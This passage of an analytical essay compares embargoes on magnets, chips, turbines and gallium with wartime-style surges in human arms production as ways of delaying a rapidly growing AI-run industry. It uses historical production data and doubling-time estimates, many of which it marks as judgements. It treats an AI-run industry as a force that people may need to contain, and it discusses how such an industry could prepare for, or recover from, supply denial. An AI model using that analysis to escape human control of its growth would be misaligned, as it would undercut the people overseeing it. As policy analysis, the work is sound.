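The United States also had idle workers and factories. Unemployment was still about 17% at the end of the 1930s, and war production went from 2% of total output in 1939 to 40% in 1943, according to Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. The economy grew by 78% in those four years, so war production rose 36-fold. Nearly all of that rise came from moving resources into arms, which a country can do only once. Other industries already needed steel in 1939, and its output only doubled.

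In the figures that Losman and colleagues use, total output rose 1.9-fold between 1939 and 1944. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) gives a rise of only 52%, which would cut the years gained in the table's last row by more than a third.

Historians disagree about whether the surge could have been faster. Gropman thinks it could have been, and blames friction between government, business and labour. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, suggest that the early delay in munitions may have been inevitable, and that the central planning often credited with ending it came too late to matter. The air force history describes a shortage of managers. The five leading aircraft makers employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 each five years later, and hardly anyone had run plants that size. AI systems that can manage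 factories might remove that limit for human firms too, although a firm that used them this way would become more like the AI-run industry it is competing with.

### Artillery shells since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army set out to raise its output of 155 mm artillery shells from about 14,000 a month to 100,000 by October 2025. By March 2026 output had reached 36,000, according to an inspector general's report described in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). A new factory in Mesquite, Texas, had cost the Army $469 million and had made no usable shell bodies. The Army had accepted an unproven process there because the equipment was already available. An older plant in Scranton made 15,000 shell bodies a month instead of 35,000 because of trouble upgrading its machines.

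Other countries' production surges have hit their own bottlenecks. France doubled its output from 30,000 shells a year in 2022 to 60,000 and plans to reach 150,000 in 2029. In October 2026 the only French company that makes the hollow shell bodies went into receivership, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). The US Army makes large gun barrels at a single arsenal in New York and is looking for another maker that could supply up to ten a month within three years, according to Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026). In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that Ukraine's use of one type of howitzer created demand for more than 30 barrels a month.

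Europe as a whole did better. The EU now makes more than two million shells a year, its defence commissioner says in *EU produces more than 2 million shells per year*. He gave no starting figure, but press estimates in early 2023 put European output at around 300,000. That would make the surge nearly sevenfold, or 2.7 doublings, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

All of these were peacetime efforts with limited budgets and no rationing of civilian goods. A frightened government could do better, but it would still have to build the plants and get them working. American plans to raise missile output show the usual pace. Yearly capacity for the PAC-3 interceptor is due to rise from about 600 to 2,000 by 2030, and rocket motors are the main constraint, according to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*.

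### When a halt buys more time than a surge

A surge is worth less time the faster the AI-run industry grows. A complete halt is worth the same time at any speed, because an industry that stands still for two and a half years ends up two and a half years behind. A halt of D years therefore buys more than a surge by a factor of S whenever the industry's doubling time is below

D / log₂ S

For a halt of 2.5 years, about what a complete loss of magnets might cause, that threshold is 0.5 years against a surge like the American munitions programme and 1.8 years against one like the recent rise in American shell output. At Binder's doubling time of 1.2 years, the halt would therefore have a larger effect than the shell surge but a smaller one than the munitions surge.

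The time gained by a surge in human production depends on the AI-run industry's doubling time when it would catch up with human production. An industry that starts small may take four years to double the first time but only about one year once it is large enough to rival human factories. The surge would then gain correspondingly less time, while an early halt to the industry's growth would still delay it by the full length of the halt.

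The munitions surge came mostly from shifting production from other goods to weapons, and an AI-run industry could do the same. Binder's fastest-growing economy consists largely of construction, machinery and metals. If a hundredth of it made weapons, its managers could raise that share twentyfold by giving up some growth. They could not match the rise in total output that a human surge also brings, because in Binder's scenario their plants already run near their limit. In the American wartime record, that rise was about 0.9 of a doubling.

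A surge in one product still matters if that product decides the outcome quickly or the AI-run industry cannot switch in time. But a surge could be worth at most 28-fold, and a value between two- and sevenfold is a better estimate.

### What each denial would cost

The next table assumes that the industry would otherwise double every year and that suppliers cut it off without warning. *The AI Industrial Explosion* supports that pace for a mature industry. It counts construction delays sector by sector and finds a growth rate of 0.68 a year, which means doubling in almost exactly one year. An industry that doubled every nine months would lose a third more doublings from a halt of the same length.

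Entries marked E (evidence) come from observations or published estimates of today's industry. Entries marked J are judgements about an AI-run industry, which does not exist today.

| Input | Stock in hand | Replacement time | Effect on growth | Doublings lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Installed machines, which run for years with servicing (E) and perhaps one to several years without it (J) | About 11 years for China to make a first working chip, if it meets the 2030 date (E for progress so far); 5 to 10 years for an AI-run industry (J) | Slows it | 0.7 to 1.4 of computing power over five years (J) |
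| New leading-edge chips | 31 million chips worldwide in mid-2026 (E); enough for 2.7 to 5.5 years, depending on how many the industry holds (J) | 3 to 6 years with lithography machines in hand (J) | None at first, then stops it | 0 to 3 (J) |
| Rare-earth magnets | About seven weeks at carmakers in 2025 (E); perhaps six months with planning (J) | 2 to 3 years (J), since new plants outside China took 2 to 3.5 years to build (E) | Stops robot production | 1.6 to 2.9 (J) |
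| Gallium | Probably months (J) | 1 to 2 years (J) | Slows it | 0 to 0.5 (J) |
| Large turbines and transformers | Spare gas plant capacity equal to a third of US electricity output (E), or just under two years' growth (J) | 3 to 5 years for a modest turbine, 1 to 2 for simple transformers (J) | Slows it | 0.6 to 1.5 over three years (J) |

Every figure in the last column is a judgement, because nobody has ever cut off supplies to an industry that was doubling each year. The magnet row has the best support, though China's 2025 controls provide evidence only about the stock, not the replacement time.

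The low end of the magnet range assumes a six-month stock and two years to replace the supply, while the high end assumes a seven-week stock and three years. Both assume that motors have no substitute for neodymium magnets, so the true loss should be lower. The chip range uses Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match a brain. If the true requirement is ten times higher, an industry holding a tenth of the world's chips would be short of chips from the first day and could lose three to six doublings.

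### Denial before robots are numerous

Suppose suppliers cut off the industry while it has 100,000 robots and still relies mostly on people who take an AI's instructions. Doubling the number of robots each year for three years would take 700,000 more, containing about 2,800 tonnes of magnets. Factories outside China make about 13,000 tonnes a year, so the industry could outbid other customers for what it needs, and a Chinese refusal would hardly affect it. Denial at this stage works only if Japanese and European magnet makers also refuse to sell.

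If they all refused, the industry would need its own magnet factory, though a small one would do. Building it would take people two to three years, with few robots to speed the work. Because growth is slow at the beginning, the halt would seem to set the industry back only a little, perhaps 0.6 of a doubling if it was taking four years to double. But later, once the industry was doubling every year, it would be about 2.5 doublings smaller than it would have been at that date without the halt.

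Early denial also does not reduce the tenfold gain that Forethought expects from better management of human workers. Human-run factories could follow the same management advice, and then both sides would gain equally.

### Denial after two or three doublings

An industry might instead grow from one million robots to eight million before its suppliers refuse to sell to it. To double again, it would need 32,000 tonnes of magnets, more than twice what factories outside China make in a year. A refusal by China alone would then stop most of its growth, and smuggling on that scale would be hard to hide.

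But the industry would have had three years to prepare. If it began building a magnet factory when it had a million robots, and the factory took three years, the refusal would not slow its growth. If it was cut off after two doublings, with six months' stock, it would lose about 0.6 of a doubling. Only an industry that had made no preparations would lose the full 2.6 doublings, and one run by capable AI systems would have little reason to be unprepared, since carmakers' troubles in 2025 were widely reported.

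Waiting also leaves a larger industry in place. By Binder's figure, eight million robots do the work of 32 million people, and they keep working when the supply of new magnets stops. An industry that can't grow past 100,000 robots is a much smaller problem for everyone else.

### Denial that leaks

Smuggling helps an embargoed industry more if the smuggled supply grows with the industry. Suppose an industry has a million robots, is building 690,000 a year, and would double in size every year, but its suppliers cut off its magnets for three years. Without smuggling, it loses three doublings. If smugglers bring in a fixed amount, enough for 20% of its production when the embargo began, it loses about 2.5. Even if they bring in as many magnets as it originally bought, it loses 1.4, because the number it needs to keep doubling grows while the smuggled supply stays fixed.

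A leak that keeps pace with demand weakens the embargo far more. If it always covers half of what the industry wants, growth halves and the industry loses 1.5 doublings over three years. If it covers 80%, the industry loses 0.6 doublings. Magnet smugglers would have to expand about as fast as the industry, which should be possible for a while when the first shipments are small.

The American chip controls are the best real example of denial. By the crude estimate in the last section, they left China with 40 to 50 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had, a loss of 1 to 1.3 doublings over about four years. The US Army's shell production rose by close to the same number of doublings over a similar period.

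The table compares the magnet scenarios with two production surges, one of 1.4 doublings, like the recent growth in American shell production, and one of 4.8 doublings, like the growth in American munitions production during the war. It assumes annual doublings and a three-year replacement time.

| Scenario | Doublings lost | Against a surge of 1.4 doublings | Against a surge of 4.8 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
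| 100,000 robots, only China refuses | Close to 0 | Loses | Loses |
| 100,000 robots, all magnet makers refuse | About 2.5 | Wins | Loses |
| Four to eight million robots, industry unprepared | About 2.6 | Wins | Loses |
| Four to eight million robots, factory begun at one million | 0 to 0.6 | Loses | Loses |
| Leak covers half of growing demand | 1.5 | About equal | Loses |
| Leak covers 80% of growing demand | 0.6 | Loses | Loses |

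### Inputs that were already scarce

Refusing to supply a buyer takes away only what the buyer would otherwise have received. Five years without new lithography machines would leave an AI-run industry with 2.8 fewer doublings of computing power if its stock of chips would otherwise have doubled every year, but only 0.7 fewer at the pace ASML plans. The second figure is smaller because the industry would not have received enough machines to double its stock every year anyway.

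A new customer would likewise lose little if makers refused to sell it large gas turbines, because they are sold out for years. A refusal would matter more to a customer that had already booked its turbines.

Magnets differ because Chinese factories could supply a doubling robot population for six or seven years, so almost all the early growth depends on continued sales. After that, the industry would outgrow the world's magnet factories and have to build its own, whatever China did. Denial would force the industry to build them several years earlier, before it had enough robots and metal to do so easily.

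### Inputs that human factories also need

When an input is scarce, refusing one customer leaves more for the others. Suppose the AI-run industry and human firms start with equal stocks of chips, and both stocks would grow 3.7-fold over five years. If ASML refuses to sell the industry new machines, the industry's stock grows only 2.3-fold. If those machines go to human chipmakers instead, human firms' stock grows 5.1-fold. The industry loses 0.7 of a doubling and human firms gain nearly 0.5, so the balance shifts toward human firms by about 1.15 doublings. If the estimate of the human surge already includes those extra machines, adding the diversion again would count it twice.

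The opposite happens when a refusal covers a whole country. Chinese customs officers can stop magnets going to the United States much more easily than they can tell an AI-run buyer from a carmaker. But an embargo on that scale would also cut off the magnets for motors in American missiles, drones and machine tools, and the gallium for American radars. If the magnet embargo set the AI-run industry back 2.5 doublings but kept human output flat when it might have risen 2.6-fold (about 1.4 doublings), the balance would shift by only 1.1 doublings.

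Human firms would also find substitutes for magnets, but companies that must make a profit would do so more slowly than an industry willing to pay any price. A broad embargo could therefore hurt the human production surge for longer than it hurt the AI-run industry.

### Several refusals at once

The losses in the table of inputs cannot be added together, because growth depends on whichever input is tightest at the time. An industry that has stopped building robots for lack of magnets has less use for new turbines and gallium. Suppose that losing magnets alone would reduce growth by 2.6 doublings, gallium by 0.5 and turbines by 0.6. Losing all three might reduce it by little more than 2.6.

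The extra capital that poor substitutes require adds up across embargoes. If one embargo forces the industry to use 20% more capital and another 30% more, it needs 50% more altogether, which in Binder's model lengthens a doubling time of 1.2 years to 1.8 years.

One embargo can also prolong another. A magnet factory needs presses, furnaces and electricity. If a transformer shortage delays the factory by a year, a halt of 2.6 years becomes 3.6, even though the shortage alone would hardly have slowed the industry. Germany's synthetic rubber plants depended on its fuel plants in the same way. A second embargo is therefore most useful when it covers something the industry needs to work around the first, which makes magnet-making equipment a better choice than gallium.

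Refusing several supplies can also cause one shortage after another. Magnets would run out within months and chips only after years. An industry with a tenth of the world's chips might stop growing for two and a half years for lack of magnets, resume growth, and run short of computing around the fifth year.

### The best case for denial

That sequence is the strongest argument that denial could outweigh any surge. A magnet embargo would deprive the industry of about 2.5 doublings. If the industry also had no lithography machines and needed eight years to make leading-edge chips, the chip shortage would deprive it of about three more. The total of 5.5 exceeds the 4.8 doublings that the United States gained in munitions. That surge also drew on mass unemployment and started from a tiny arms industry, conditions that few countries could reproduce. A shorter doubling time would favour denial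 further. Human chipmakers would also get the machines that the industry could not buy.

The sequence requires an industry that lacks both magnets and chips, which in practice means one in a neutral country. Both blocs would also have to refuse to supply it, early and with almost no leaks. For an industry inside either bloc, 2 to 3 doublings is a more reasonable upper limit. That is still more than a surge like the recent one in American shell production, or the wartime rise in total American output.

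### The best case for saying that it only postpones

An AI-run industry that survived an embargo would have built its own magnet factories, as the United States built synthetic rubber plants during its rubber shortage. After that, suppliers could never threaten it with the same embargo.

Robot production could also catch up after a halt. During the halt, AI systems could design better robots and direct people to keep building power stations and steelworks. Robot-making is a small enough part of Binder's fastest-growing mix to expand much faster than the whole. If the halt left robot production 2.6 doublings behind its earlier path, and production then doubled every five months, as American synthetic rubber production did, it would gain about 1.4 doublings a year on that path and catch up in a little under two years.

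This last step is only partly right. If robots supply most of the labour, the rest of the industry will have slowed too, and there will be no idle factories ready for them. An industry that still employed tens of millions of people would recover much faster than one that ran on robots. Denial is therefore easiest to recover from when it comes early, while people still do most of the work, provided those people stay.

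The AI-run industry eventually passes any fixed level of human output, so a production surge, like an embargo, only delays the date when that happens. If the industry doubles once a year, a surge like the one in shells delays it by 1.4 years, and a complete, unannounced magnet embargo delays it by about 2.5. Doing both would delay it by nearly four years if the embargo spared human factories. With two or three years' warning, the embargo might not delay it at all, but the surge would still delay it by 1.4 years.
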